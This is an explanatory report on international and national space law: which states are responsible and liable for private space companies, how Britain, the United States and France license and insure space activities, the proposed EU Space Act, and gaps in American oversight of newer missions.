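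## Which state must answer for a company that works across borders?

More than one state must usually answer for a company that works across borders. Most national space laws rest on the assumption that a state is responsible both for companies of its own nationality and for anyone who runs a space activity from its territory. Three states can therefore be responsible for a company with ties to three countries. Liability for damage instead falls on the states involved in the launch, and it stays with them even if the satellite later passes to an owner they have never dealt with.

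### What makes an activity "national"

Von der Dunk sorts experts on the meaning of "national activities" into three schools. The first reads the phrase as "activities of nationals", so a state is responsible for its own citizens and companies wherever they work. Nelson, in Völkerrechtsblog, calls this the traditional interpretation. Its supporters rely on Article IX's reference to a state's "nationals", but Schmeichel reads that reference the opposite way.

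A more practical weakness is that a company's nationality can be hard to determine. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice looked to where a company was incorporated and had its headquarters. Von der Dunk notes that later rulings, some from the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, cast doubt on whether that test applies generally, and that the main place of business or the shareholders' nationality might also count. The first school also places too little responsibility on the host country. If a foreign company runs its satellites from a control room there, the host is not responsible, even though only its police can enter and stop the operation.

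The second school equates national activities with those for which the state is a launching state. This reading is attractive because the same governments would answer for a breach and pay for damage. But an activity may continue for years after the launch, and its operator may change. If a company buys a satellite already in orbit and its government had no part in the launch, that government would not be responsible for anything the company did with the satellite. It is also hard to explain why the drafters would have used two different phrases for the same states.

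The third school defines national activities as those under the state's jurisdiction, meaning its legal power to make rules for people and enforce them. Stotler (2025) credits Bin Cheng with this reading. A state can have jurisdiction because the operator works on its territory or has its nationality, or because the satellite is on its register. Supporters of this reading argue that a state should be responsible for what it has the legal means to control. The reading has some support in the Moon Agreement and the 1982 resolution on satellite television, which both refer to activities under a state's jurisdiction.

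Von der Dunk adds that general international law takes the same approach to state responsibility, but this claim is doubtful and weakens the argument from control. The International Law Commission declined to attribute private conduct to a state merely because of the actor's nationality or residence.

The third school's weakness is that it often makes several states responsible at once. Von der Dunk does not think this is insurmountable, because the law already has ways of handling overlapping jurisdiction, such as extraditing suspects and letting courts decline cases that belong more naturally in another country. These methods settle which state gets to act, but are less help in deciding which one is to blame when none of them acted. Jurisdiction over a national abroad can also be hard to enforce. A government may order its company to switch off a satellite, but it cannot send officers into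 a control room in another country without that country's consent.

National laws mostly follow the third school. *Scoping National Space Law* (von der Dunk, 2019) surveys the legislation of 28 jurisdictions, counting Hong Kong separately from China. Seventeen regulate private space activity in general, and fifteen of these cover, at least in principle, both nationals and activities carried on from national territory. The exceptions are Belgium and the Netherlands, which lean toward the second school but can extend their laws to nationals. Britain began with a law for its own nationals and added launches from its territory in 2018. A 2013 General Assembly resolution also recommends covering both. Von der Dunk concludes that the meaning of "national activities" is no longer in doubt.

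Licensing laws are imperfect evidence of how states interpret Article VI, because a government may want to control more than it believes it is responsible for. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, suggests that states may pass broad laws to protect themselves in case a broad interpretation prevails, although he agrees that such laws help to confirm that interpretation. Some laws are also narrower. According to von der Dunk's own notes, the American licensing rule for satellite communications applies only to activities from American territory, while France and South Africa in principle license activities other than launches only for their own nationals. Even so, the broad interpretation has far more state practice behind it than any other.

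### One "appropriate State Party" or several

Responsibility may fall on several states, but Article VI requires "the appropriate State Party", in the singular, to authorize and supervise a company. Von der Dunk thinks the older wording, "the State concerned", referred fairly clearly to a responsible state. The treaty gives no test for which state is "appropriate".

Scholars have proposed several tests, which would assign responsibility to the launching state, the state most closely involved in the activity, or the state from whose territory the company mainly conducts the activity. The second test leaves open how to judge which state is most closely involved. The territorial test has the practical advantage that the regulator can inspect the control room.

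Under von der Dunk's compromise, several states may be responsible for one activity, but the singular in "the appropriate State Party" means that at least one of them must set up a procedure and license the activity. The others may license it too, and von der Dunk expects that they often will, since they could also face a complaint. Pedrazzi goes further and accepts that a private activity can have more than one "appropriate" state.

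The two views differ most when no state has licensed the company. If only one state is appropriate, each government can say the duty belonged to another, and the complaining state has to work out which one had it. If several are appropriate, all of them have broken the treaty. Von der Dunk's view better fits the treaty's singular wording, "the appropriate State Party", but Pedrazzi's leaves a victim in a stronger position.

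The opposite problem is a company that needs three licenses for one satellite. The 2013 resolution, which von der Dunk quotes, addresses this by roughly giving priority to the state from whose territory the activity is carried on. A state should secure its jurisdiction over activities carried on from its territory. It should also authorize what its citizens and companies do elsewhere, but if another state is already exercising jurisdiction, it should consider "forbearing from duplicative requirements". The resolution is not binding, and so far every state with a licensing law has treated itself as an appropriate state.

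### Who pays for damage

Liability has a much clearer starting point, the launching state. Under Article VII and the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), usually called the 1972 Liability Convention, this is any state that launches a space object, procures its launch (for example by paying another country to carry its satellite), or provides the territory or facility for the launch. A single launch can therefore have four launching states, or more if several states share a role. States that launch jointly are jointly and severally liable, so the victim's government can claim the whole sum from any one of them. The state that pays can then seek a contribution from the others. They may agree in advance how to share the cost, but their agreement cannot reduce what the victim may demand from each.

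When a company buys a launch, it is unclear whether its government becomes a launching state by procurement. The text mentions only a state that procures, so a narrow reading excludes private purchases. A broad reading includes them because Article VI puts private activities on the same footing as governmental ones. Von der Dunk sets out both readings and shows how far the broad one might extend. Britain's 1986 law required a license for procuring a launch, and critics complained that even a bank financing a satellite might need one.

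Only states have territory, so any launch from land has at least one liable state, however private the venture is. Von der Dunk reports that the territory clause was a kind of "lock" on the system until Sea Launch, a commercial consortium, began launching rockets from the high seas, where no state is sovereign.

Some authors concluded that private launches from the open ocean fall outside the Liability Convention. According to Pedrazzi, the prevailing view is that if Article VI attributes a company's activity to its national state, that state is itself "the State which launches", wherever the rocket takes off. This view depends on the traditional reading of Article VI. On the narrow reading, a company's conduct remains its own, so these launches do fall outside the Convention unless the launch platform counts as a facility of the state whose company owns it.

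The Convention imposes absolute liability for damage on the ground and fault liability for damage in space because of what the victim can be expected to prove. A farmer whose barn is hit by a rocket stage, or even the farmer's government, may be unable to find out what went wrong with the rocket. The drafters also favored absolute liability on the ground because they regarded spaceflight as close to an ultra-hazardous activity. In orbit, as von der Dunk explains, both sides operate spacecraft and have roughly equal technology, so the claimant must prove fault. The Convention does not define fault, and there is no agreed technical standard for how careful an operator must be.

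Some accidents involve both absolute and fault-based liability. If two satellites collide and the wreckage falls on a third country, the United Nations convention makes the launching states of both satellites absolutely liable to that country, which can recover full compensation from either side. The two sides then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish who was at fault.

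States have formally used the Convention only once. On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet military satellite with a nuclear power source, came down over northern Canada and scattered debris, some of it lethally radioactive, across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Pedrazzi recounts that Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979. The debris had struck no people or buildings, so Canada asked for about C$6 million for the extra cost of finding and removing it. Canada argued that the contamination had damaged property by making the land unfit for use.

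Canada and the Soviet Union settled the Cosmos 954 claim by a protocol of 2 April 1981. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of the claim, according to Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention (1972)*, and never explicitly accepted liability. In 1992, a non-binding General Assembly resolution supported Canada on the main legal point by declaring that compensation under the Convention includes the cost of search, recovery and clean-up. An Orbital Radar entry reviewed in September 2026 still lists Cosmos 954 as the only formal case.

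Identifying the responsible state was about as easy as it could be in the case of Cosmos 954, because the Soviet government had launched its own satellite on its own rocket and nobody disputed whose it was. Canada still waited more than three years to receive half of what it had claimed.

### Who keeps control

Under Article VIII, the state of registry "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over a space object and any crew. The 1975 Registration Convention limits this role to launching states. A launching state must enter the object in its register, and if there are several, they decide together which one will do so.

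Von der Dunk points out that the word "retain" implies that the state already had some jurisdiction, which registration extends into orbit. This can be valuable to a country that hosts launches. Once a foreign customer's satellite separates from the rocket and the customer's own ground station takes over, the host no longer has control over the operator but remains liable for the satellite. If the host insists on being the state of registry, it keeps at least a legal right to give orders.

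The registering state's right to jurisdiction and control matters less for a satellite than for a crewed spacecraft. A satellite has no one on board to govern, and its operators on Earth are usually subject to the ordinary laws of the country where they work. Von der Dunk therefore finds that registration matters mainly for crewed missions. Pedrazzi gives registration a larger role, as a way to channel responsibility and liability toward a single state without releasing the others.

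### One satellite and four countries

Suppose a company incorporated in country A runs a satellite from a control room in country B. It buys the launch from a company in country C, which launches from C's territory. Five years later it sells the satellite, still in orbit, to a firm in country D, which operates it from D. All four countries are parties to the treaties. Assume that the company's purchase makes A a launching state, and that A and C agree that A will register the satellite. The table applies the third school's view of responsibility.

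| | At launch | In operation | After the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible under Article VI | C for the launch; A and B for the satellite | A and B | D, and arguably A |
| Launching states, liable under the Convention | A and C | A and C | A and C |
| Legal control as state of registry | A | A | A |
| Territory of the control room | B | B | D |

If the rocket fails and wreckage destroys a house in a fifth country, E, that country can claim the full amount from either A or C without proving fault, because the Convention treats an attempted launch as a launch. B owes nothing under the Convention, even if the company's whole engineering team works there. (Nor would a country whose only link was that one of its companies had supplied the satellite's software.)

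Suppose that while operating the satellite, the company repeatedly steers it into the path of E's weather satellite, in breach of Article IX. No damage follows, so E has a claim based on responsibility but not on liability. Under the first school, A is responsible because the company has its nationality. Under the second, A and C are responsible, although C has had no contact with the satellite since it left the rocket. Under the third, A and B are responsible. If B has licensed the control room, the 2013 resolution would let A consider leaving the licensing to B, but A would still be responsible if the company broke the treaty. E would probably do best to complain to both A and B.

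The sale separates control from liability. The operator and its control room are now in D, and under the first and third schools D is responsible for what the firm does. But D took no part in the launch and cannot become a launching state afterward. Von der Dunk puts the rule as "once a launching state, always a launching state". If the satellite later falls on a village in E, A and C are liable for the whole loss. D owes nothing under the Convention, even though only its inspectors could have entered the control room. The villagers could try suing the firm in D's courts, but any compensation would depend on D's own law and on whether the firm could pay.

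A cannot easily transfer the registration to D either, because the Registration Convention allows only a launching state to be the state of registry, and D is not one. A formally keeps jurisdiction over the satellite but needs D's help to enforce an order against the people operating it. A could protect itself by refusing to approve the sale unless the buyer or D promises to reimburse it, and many licenses contain indemnity terms. The buyer or D would then bear the final cost, but E could still claim against A.

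A collision in orbit is worse for the victim, because liability then requires fault by a launching state or by "persons for whom it is responsible". Suppose the firm in D ignores a warning and hits E's satellite. A and C did nothing wrong, and D, whose company was careless, is not a launching state. On the wording of the Convention, E may have nobody to claim from, unless A is still responsible for the firm because the satellite remains on A's register. The third school's question of whether registration alone makes an activity "national" could therefore decide whether E gets anything under the Convention. E could still hold D responsible under Article VI if the firm broke a rule of international law.

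If the company's purchase did not make A a launching state, C would be the only one. C would have to register the satellite, and C alone would remain liable for it while the company operated it from B and after the sale to D, even though the operator was never C's national and never worked on C's territory.

Governments sometimes tell each other when a satellite passes from one state's supervision to another's. The United States registered the communications satellite EchoStar XXIII in 2017. When it passed to British supervision in 2019, Britain notified the United Nations under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, which asks states to share information about their space activities. Other governments could then see whom to approach about the satellite's operation, but the notice did not change who had launched it.

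## How did national licensing laws put the duty into practice?

Governments put Article VI into practice by passing laws that forbid private space activity without a license, though most took a long time. Norway legislated in 1969, two years after the treaty opened for signature. The United States took 17 years, Britain 19 and France 41. The laws are similar in design but differ on which activities need a license and how much of the cost of an accident the government will pay.

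### From treaty to statute

Norway had reason to act early because scientists were already firing research rockets from Andøya, north of the Arctic Circle. Its three-section law forbids anyone to launch an object into outer space from Norwegian territory, ships or aircraft without a ministry's permission. Norwegians also need permission to launch from places outside any state's sovereignty, such as the high seas. The law does not regulate what happens to a satellite after launch.

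In the United States, the first private rocket to reach space flew before there was any law on private launches. On 9 September 1982, a Houston company, Space Services Inc., launched Conestoga 1 from a cattle ranch on Matagorda Island, off the Texas coast. The rocket, built around a surplus Minuteman missile motor, climbed to about 300 kilometers and fell into the Gulf of Mexico. No federal agency was responsible for licensing private launches, so the company got separate approvals from several agencies. The State Department treated a rocket leaving the country as an arms export and issued an export license. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared the airspace, and the Federal Communications Commission licensed the radio.

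These improvised approvals probably satisfied Article VI, which requires authorization but not a statute. The government knew about the flight and could have stopped it, and a suborbital flight lasting minutes needs little continuing supervision. But an export license would have been a poor way to supervise a satellite for fifteen years, and a company planning a launch could not tell in advance which agency might object.

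President Reagan made the Department of Transportation the lead agency in February 1984, and Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Act that October. The Act requires a license for launches from American territory and for launches by American citizens and companies abroad. Congress extended the licensing requirement to re-entry in 1998.

Britain followed with the *Outer Space Act 1986*, which took effect in the summer of 1989. According to a note on the bill in i-law, a legal database, licensing would meet the Outer Space Treaty's requirement of authorization and continuing supervision, and a duty on companies to repay the government for claims would deal with the Liability Convention.

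France did not pass a licensing law until June 2008, although it had hosted commercial launches from French Guiana since the 1980s. For most of that time it could manage without one because its space agency was a major shareholder in the launch company Arianespace, and agreements with the company and the European Space Agency did much of what a license would have done. Satellite operators were harder to supervise without a law. When Eutelsat, an intergovernmental organization in Paris, became a private French company in 2001, France had a large private operator to supervise.

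About 30 states, roughly a quarter of the treaty's 118 parties, have laws on private space activity. This count combines the 28 jurisdictions in von der Dunk's 2019 survey with newer laws in countries such as Slovenia and Liechtenstein. Many of the other parties have no space companies, but a country without a law may have no way to stop the first one that appears. Von der Dunk suspects that most states that did legislate set the scope of their laws without consciously choosing an interpretation of Article VI.

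### A British license from application to disposal

The *Outer Space Act 1986* is a convenient example because it covers a mission from start to finish in fifteen short sections. Suppose a British company wants to launch a small imaging satellite on an American rocket and control it from Canada.

The company needs a license because the Act applies to British nationals and companies that launch a space object, procure its launch, operate it or carry on any other activity in outer space. Parliament originally applied the Act both in Britain and abroad. The *Space Industry Act 2018* took over activities carried on in the United Kingdom and left the older Act with the rest. If the company moved its control room to Glasgow, it would therefore need a license under each Act, one to procure the American launch and the other to operate the satellite. The Civil Aviation Authority, which issues both,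 expects many organizations to be in this position. (Canada has its own licensing law for imaging satellites, so the company might need a Canadian license as well.)

The Civil Aviation Authority, in its March 2026 guide for applicants, recommends applying at least six months before the company needs the license. Under the *Outer Space Act 1986*, the government may grant a license only if it is satisfied that the activities will not endanger public health or the safety of people or property, will be consistent with Britain's international obligations, and will not harm national security. The condition on international obligations makes compliance with the whole Outer Space Treaty part of the review, so an official could not license the company to test a weapon on the Moon.

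The safety review covers questions such as how likely the satellite is to hit something, whether it can move out of the way, and whether any of it would reach the ground after re-entry. It also covers debris, since a dead satellite left in a busy orbit endangers other people's property for years. The security review is broader than the treaty requires. An official might object to the sharpness of the satellite's pictures or to a foreign investor in the company, even if neither breaches an international rule.

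If the application succeeds, the license states what the company may do and for how long. Its conditions are the main means of continuing supervision. Under the *Outer Space Act 1986*, these conditions may allow officials to inspect the company's facilities and test its equipment, and may require the company to report the date and place of launch and the satellite's basic orbit. The company may need approval before deliberately changing that orbit, and may have to report an accidental change immediately. A license can also require insurance against claims by third parties (people outside the mission) and set rules for disposing of the satellite when operations end.

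Britain enters some of the reported details in a national register of space objects, which lets it meet its duty under the Registration Convention to tell the United Nations what it has put into orbit.

A company with a British license ordinarily needs the government's written consent to transfer it to a buyer. This lets Britain, which remains a launching state after a sale, refuse a buyer it cannot supervise.

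The government can suspend, vary or revoke a license if the company breaks a condition, or if public health, national security or an international obligation requires it. It can order a company that has no license or ignores its conditions to stop operating or dispose of the satellite. If the company does not comply, a magistrate can issue a warrant letting officials act directly, for example by entering the control room and sending the commands themselves. Operating without a license, lying to obtain one and breaking its conditions are crimes, punishable under the 1986 Act by a fine. A company has a defense if it took all reasonable precautions, but on the traditional reading of Article VI, the British government would have no such defense against another state.

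A British warrant has no force in this company's Canadian control room, but officials could still prosecute the company in Britain or seek a court order against it there. Supervision depends heavily on what the operator reports, because radar and telescopes can detect a change in a satellite's orbit but may not reveal that its operator has neglected its batteries or computer security.

### What American and French licenses cover

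The FAA licenses launches and re-entries, not missions as a whole. For the satellite in the example, the American rocket company would need an FAA license for the flight, and the FAA would check that carrying the satellite did not threaten safety, American security or the country's treaty obligations. The FAA's role would end once the satellite was in orbit. Other agencies license radio communications and private imaging satellites under separate laws, so it is unclear which license, if any, covers some newer activities in orbit.

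French law is closer to the British model. It requires authorization for launches from and returns to French territory, and for launches and returns by French operators elsewhere. French companies also need authorization to procure a launch or control an object in orbit, and a company needs it to transfer control of a satellite. Unlike French law, Britain's 2018 Act also covers foreign companies that operate satellites from Britain.

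The penalties are small compared with the price of a satellite. France can fine an unauthorized operator €200,000. The American launch statute sets a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, and counts each day a violation continues as a separate violation. Losing permission to launch is probably a greater threat to a company that plans to fly again.

### Who pays after an accident

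Insurance and indemnity rules determine how much the company ultimately contributes to the compensation a launching state owes under the Liability Convention. They generally don't cover a breach that causes no damage. The *Outer Space Act 1986*, for instance, requires a company to indemnify the government against claims "in respect of damage or loss", so if a company's satellite repeatedly blocked another country's path without causing damage, the government would have to make any apology itself.

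Britain originally made companies bear the entire financial risk, with no upper limit. An opinion piece in HuffPost UK, *Space Growth Plans May be Stunted by Risk Issues*, compared this with the arrangement in other countries. Operators there covered the "maximum probable loss", the estimated loss from the worst accident reasonably likely to happen, which an insurer could price. The government covered the much larger "maximum possible loss". British companies had to insure against the first and bear the second as well. Because no company can buy unlimited insurance, a single very unlikely accident could in theory have bankrupted an operator that had complied with its license.

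George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, promised in March 2011 to change this, and Mondaq reported a plan to limit the indemnity to €60 million for most missions. The limit took effect on 1 October 2015, according to UKspace's *Advance notification of the introduction of a liability cap* (2015). Since then, licenses under the 1986 Act have had to specify a maximum indemnity.

The 2018 Act made unlimited liability possible again for activities in Britain, because it allowed a license to contain a limit but did not require one. The UK Parliament's *Space Industry (Indemnities) Act 2025* (2025) made a limit compulsory, and European Spaceflight's *The UK Amends Launch Liability Rules as RFA Prepares for Inaugural Flight* reports that the change took effect on 18 February 2026. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, licenses typically already contained a €60 million cap, so the new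 Act mainly gave investors certainty that the next license would have one too. A news report reposted by ISS Tracker, *UK caps launch liability in timely boost for nascent domestic market*, describes operators as having faced unlimited liability until the change, but this was true only as a legal possibility.

For satellites, Britain has now gone further. The UK government's *Consultation on Orbital Liabilities, Insurance, Charging and Space Sustainability* (2026) sets three limits on what operators would owe the government for international claims: £50 million by default, £20 million, and zero. These apply to orbital license applications received after 1 December 2026. The lower limits are meant to reward operators that meet security and sustainability criteria. The zero limit is the reverse of the 1986 rule. The limits give companies a financial reason to operate responsibly before anything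 goes wrong, but taxpayers take on the whole risk of the missions that officials judge to be safest. If those judgments are sound, the expected cost should be low.

The American system, which Congress created in 1988, divides losses from a licensed launch into three tiers:

1. The launch company buys insurance, or shows that it has equivalent funds, for the maximum probable loss to third parties. The FAA calculates this for each license by looking for the loss that has no more than about a one in ten million chance of being exceeded. The law caps the requirement at $500 million, or less if the insurance market cannot supply that much at a reasonable price. SpaceX had to carry the full $500 million for its giant Starship rocket.
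2. The federal government covers successful claims above the insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. Congress has to vote the money after the accident, and the cover does not extend to a company's willful misconduct.
3. Anything beyond that falls back on the launch company or whoever else is legally liable.

Congress has always set an expiry date for the second tier and then extended it. The 2015 extension covered license applications completed by 30 September 2025, and later applications are covered only if Congress extends it again.

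The American government promises to pay on the company's behalf, while a British company promises to repay its government up to the cap, however large the accident. An American company is well protected against a large accident but not an enormous one.

France combines insurance with a state guarantee. Its law makes the operator liable to victims, who need not prove fault for damage on the ground or to aircraft. Each authorization requires the operator to cover damage up to a set amount, between €50 million and €70 million. For launches from France or elsewhere in the European Economic Area, the state guarantees the rest of the damage on the ground or in the air without limit, unless the operator caused it deliberately.

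The table compares two very large accidents in which a rocket crashes into a foreign city. It assumes that the FAA required $150 million of insurance, that the American government cover is in force and Congress votes the money, and that the British and French licenses both set €60 million (about $71 million).

| Damage on the ground | American launch | British launch | French launch |
|---|---|---|---|
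| $1 billion | Insurers $150 million, government $850 million | Operator $71 million, government $929 million | Operator $71 million, government $929 million |
| $6 billion | Insurers $150 million, government about $4 billion, operator about $1.85 billion | Operator $71 million, government about $5.93 billion | Operator $71 million, government about $5.93 billion |

The foreign government is entitled to full compensation in every case. European Spaceflight quotes the space lawyer Sarah Madden as saying that the British reform caps the operator's share but leaves the state with unlimited international liability. For the smaller accident, the American company's insurers pay about twice as much as the European operators, because the FAA bases the insurance on how dangerous the particular launch is.

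The Liability Convention excludes claims by nationals of the launching state, so people injured by their own country's rocket need protection from national law. Britain's Space Industry Act 2018 therefore lets people in the United Kingdom claim compensation from the operator for injury or damage caused by a licensed flight, without having to prove negligence.

### The 2013 recommendations

By the 2010s, states had enough national space laws for a working group of the UN subcommittee on space law to compare. The group studied them and drafted recommendations, which the General Assembly adopted as Resolution 68/74 on 11 December 2013. The resolution is non-binding, and its preamble presents it as a guide for countries writing a law, not as an official interpretation of the treaty.

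Its eight recommendations roughly follow the stages of a license. A law should define which activities it covers, such as launching, re-entry and operating satellites, and should apply both within the state's territory and to its nationals abroad. A named national authority should grant permission under clear and predictable procedures. The license conditions should reflect the state's treaty obligations and minimize risks to people, the environment and property. They can include technical standards on debris and a check of the applicant's expertise.

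For continuing supervision, the resolution suggests on-site inspections or a general duty to report, backed by suspension, revocation or penalties. This is a low minimum, because a country could meet it by requiring an annual letter from each operator. The resolution does not specify how many inspectors a regulator needs or what they should be able to detect. Its remaining recommendations cover a national register, ways for the state to recover compensation from operators (including insurance), and continued supervision when a satellite in orbit changes owners.

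Britain's 1986 Act and France's law already did nearly everything on the resolution's list. The resolution is more useful to a country licensing its first satellite, which can adopt a tested list without having to work out what two undefined phrases in Article VI imply. But it left each country free to set its own technical rules, so a satellite approved in one country might need a redesign to be approved in another.

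### The EU Space Act

The European Commission wants to replace that variety with a single set of technical rules. On 26 June 2025 it sent the other EU institutions a proposed regulation, known as the EU Space Act, with rules on avoiding collisions, limiting debris, cybersecurity, and measuring the environmental impact of missions. The rules would also apply to foreign companies that sell space services in the EU. American companies would be among the most affected, and the United States government sent the Commission its comments on the draft in November 2025, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (April 2026)* (2026).

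Member states would remain responsible under Article VI if the proposal became law. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report on the EU Space Act* (2026) describes a revised text in which "authorisation" means only a national license. A separate EU certificate would show that a European operator meets the common technical rules, and foreign operators would go through a similar registration. For launch services, the country where the launch takes place would issue the certificate, whereas the original proposal gave that job to the country where the company is established. The change sensibly gives the review to the state that is certain to be liable for the launch.

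Certificates could still leave a state liable for a rocket whose safety requirements it had no power to tighten. Under the revised text, only the member state in charge of certification may impose stricter technical requirements than the regulation's, and only when they are objectively necessary. Suppose a French company buys a launch from Sweden. If Sweden certifies the rocket and it crashes in a third country, France may also be liable as a state that procured the launch, even though the harmonized rules prevented it from demanding a safer rocket. France might still refuse the company permission to buy the launch, but refusing over a risk that the EU rules accept would invite a legal dispute. In May 2026, the member states were still asking how the regulation would affect their liability under the Outer Space Treaty and the Liability Convention. They also worried that a second set of procedures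 would duplicate national licensing.

The EU Space Act was still a proposal in early December. The European Parliament's industry committee adopted its position in November by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and backed opening negotiations with the member states, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). Agence Europe's *Member states note progress on space act* reports that the EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, hoped for an agreement in the second half of 2026.

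The two institutions have not yet agreed. The committee wants a common method for calculating a mission's environmental footprint, with an exemption for small and medium-sized companies, while the Council's revised text drops the footprint declaration that the Commission proposed. The committee would also accept a foreign country's rules as equivalent for only four years at a time, with one possible extra year, and only if that country opened its market to European operators. Until the institutions agree, a company in the EU needs whatever license its government requires, and some member states still have no general space law.

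## Does the United States oversee every kind of private space activity?

The United States does not oversee every kind of private space activity. An American company needs a federal license to launch a rocket, bring a spacecraft back to Earth, transmit by radio or photograph the planet from orbit. No agency has clear authority over most other things a spacecraft might do, such as refueling a satellite, growing crystals in orbit or digging on the Moon. Britain's 1986 Act has no such gap because it covers launches, operations and any other activity in space. The United States has been looking for a way to close its gap since 2015, and in November 2026 it began testing a voluntary certificate for companies.

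### Three agencies

Congress has assigned authority over private space activity one industry at a time. The House Subcommittee on Space and Aeronautics' *A Review of the Office of Space Commerce’s Mission Authorization Proposal* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, describes the resulting division. The FAA licenses launches, re-entries and spaceports. From 1989 to mid-July 2026, it licensed 1,180 launches and re-entries, 151 of them in 2026. The FCC regards satellites as radio stations in space, so it licenses them under a 1934 communications law. It also sets rules on debris. Under a 1992 law, the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth.

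Suppose an American company launches a robotic craft from Florida to refuel an aging television satellite. The FAA licenses the rocket. The FCC licenses the craft's radio and reviews the company's plan for disposing of the craft. The Commerce Department licenses the craft's cameras if they can photograph the ground. But no statute gives any of these agencies authority over the docking, which is the riskiest part of the mission because a mistake could destroy both spacecraft.

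The U.S. government admits that its oversight of private space activity has gaps. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) lists manufacturing in orbit, orbital computing, satellite servicing, lunar operations and private space stations as activities that largely "fall outside of the existing legislative authorities".

Reflect Orbital wants to use a satellite called Earendil-1 to test a mirror that reflects sunlight onto the Earth. Objectors told the FCC that the mirror might harm astronomy, wildlife and aviation. Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) recounts that the FCC reviewed the satellite's radio and its debris plan, concluded that the reflector itself was outside its authority, and granted a two-year license in 2026. That was probably right under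 American law, but it means the license doesn't cover the mirror, which is the whole purpose of the mission. The same limit applies to the orbital data centers that the FCC has approved.

### How Moon Express got permission

The FAA's payload review comes closest to a review of a whole mission. Before the agency licenses a launch under the 1984 launch act, it reviews the cargo. The FAA can stop the launch of cargo that needs no other license if it decides the launch would endanger safety, national security or an American foreign policy interest.

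The FAA has used this power inconsistently, according to letters that Laura Montgomery obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and discusses in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity* (2018). In 1999, the company INTRASPACE wanted to launch a nuclear-powered tug to move other spacecraft. In a draft letter, the FAA explained that no agency would have continuing control over the tug in orbit, and that it would not license the launch without a favorable review. In 2004, the agency approved a model space habitat from Bigelow Aerospace without raising the issue. When Bigelow asked about a lunar habitat in 2014, the FAA encouraged the company to keep investing but gave no final approval.

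In August 2016 the FAA announced a favorable review of Moon Express's plan to land a robotic spacecraft on the Moon, after consulting the State Department. No statute covered lunar landings, so the FAA relied on commitments the company had made in its application about how it would conduct the mission. The agency reasoned that its power to enforce those commitments would satisfy the treaty's requirement of continuing supervision. It also warned that it might need more authority from Congress for future missions.

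This worked well enough as authorization, because a government agency had examined the mission and could have refused it. It provided much less supervision. Montgomery notes that when Congress added re-entry licensing, it emphasized that the FAA was not to exercise authority in orbit, so it is hard to see what the agency could have done if a company changed its plans after landing. This was never tested, because Moon Express never launched its lander.

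Oversight through the payload review also depends on an FAA launch license. An American company that buys a launch on a foreign rocket from foreign territory may never undergo that review.

### Can an agency block a mission because of Article VI?

Montgomery, a space lawyer who teaches at Catholic University in Washington, argues that the FAA had no right to refuse a launch for lack of oversight. The argument rests on an American doctrine under which only self-executing treaty provisions become domestic law as soon as the treaty takes effect. Other provisions still bind the United States toward other countries, but officials and courts cannot enforce them against private people until Congress passes a statute.

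The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of José Medellín and other Mexican prisoners whom it had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply, but the Supreme Court held that he could not require this, because the UN Charter's promise that each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions was not self-executing. Montgomery reasons that if a president cannot turn such a promise into domestic law, neither can the FAA.

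Montgomery gives three reasons for putting Article VI in the same category:

- The words "shall require authorization" look to future action by the government. In *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), the Supreme Court left it to Congress to carry out a treaty under which Spanish land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed".
- Article VI leaves important choices open, including what form the authorization takes and how often supervision must happen. Such choices belong to Congress.
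- Arthur Goldberg, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1967 that only the provisions he had identified were self-executing. He had named Articles IV and V, but not Article VI.

The first reason is the weakest, because Articles IV and V, which Goldberg did consider self-executing, also use "shall". The second is much better. A judge could not work out from Article VI which agency should license a lunar rover, what the application should include, or what the penalty should be for operating without a license. Montgomery is therefore probably right that a company breaks no American law by operating without authorization where no statute requires it.

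That doesn't mean the FAA must approve the launch. The payload review comes from a statute and includes a foreign policy test, and avoiding a breach of a major treaty is plainly a foreign policy interest. The launch statute also requires the government to apply it consistently with American treaty obligations. Montgomery replies that the foreign policy test covers only payloads that need no other license, and that most already have an FCC license. But on that view, a lunar mine with a radio license would be exempt from any review of its mining.

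Montgomery is more persuasive about fairness. If the FAA refuses a mission only because no regulator exists, the company can do nothing to fix the problem, and the agency has in effect treated Congress's silence as a ban. *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 Supreme Court decision, has since strengthened this side of the argument. *Regulating Outer Space* (2023) concludes from it that modest words in a statute do not by themselves create regulatory authority.

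The contrary view, which Dembling and Arons held as early as 1967, is that unregulated private activity puts the country in breach of its treaty obligations to other states. The Obama White House was more cautious, finding in a 2016 report to Congress, quoted by Montgomery, that existing licensing systems "do not, by themselves, provide clear avenues" for meeting Article VI obligations in newer kinds of missions.

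Both views can be correct because they answer different questions. A country cannot excuse a treaty breach by pointing to a gap in its own law, as the end of the *Medellín* case shows. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, and the following January the International Court of Justice found that the United States had breached the court's order to prevent the execution.

Montgomery disclaims any analysis of the country's international obligations but suggests that Congress may already have met them. Montgomery argues that Article VI does not specify that *all* private activities need authorization, so Congress can choose which ones require it. If every activity needed authorization, Montgomery asks, where would oversight stop, given that nobody thinks astronauts need a permit to brush their teeth in space?

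The example raises little difficulty, because a license for a space station covers the ordinary life of the people aboard, just as a restaurant's license covers washing the dishes. Article VI refers to "the activities of non-governmental entities" without any exception, and if countries could choose which activities it covered, they could exempt whatever they liked. Montgomery also argues that the drafting history mainly shows concern about who would pay for damage, but the negotiators dealt with damage separately, in Article VII.

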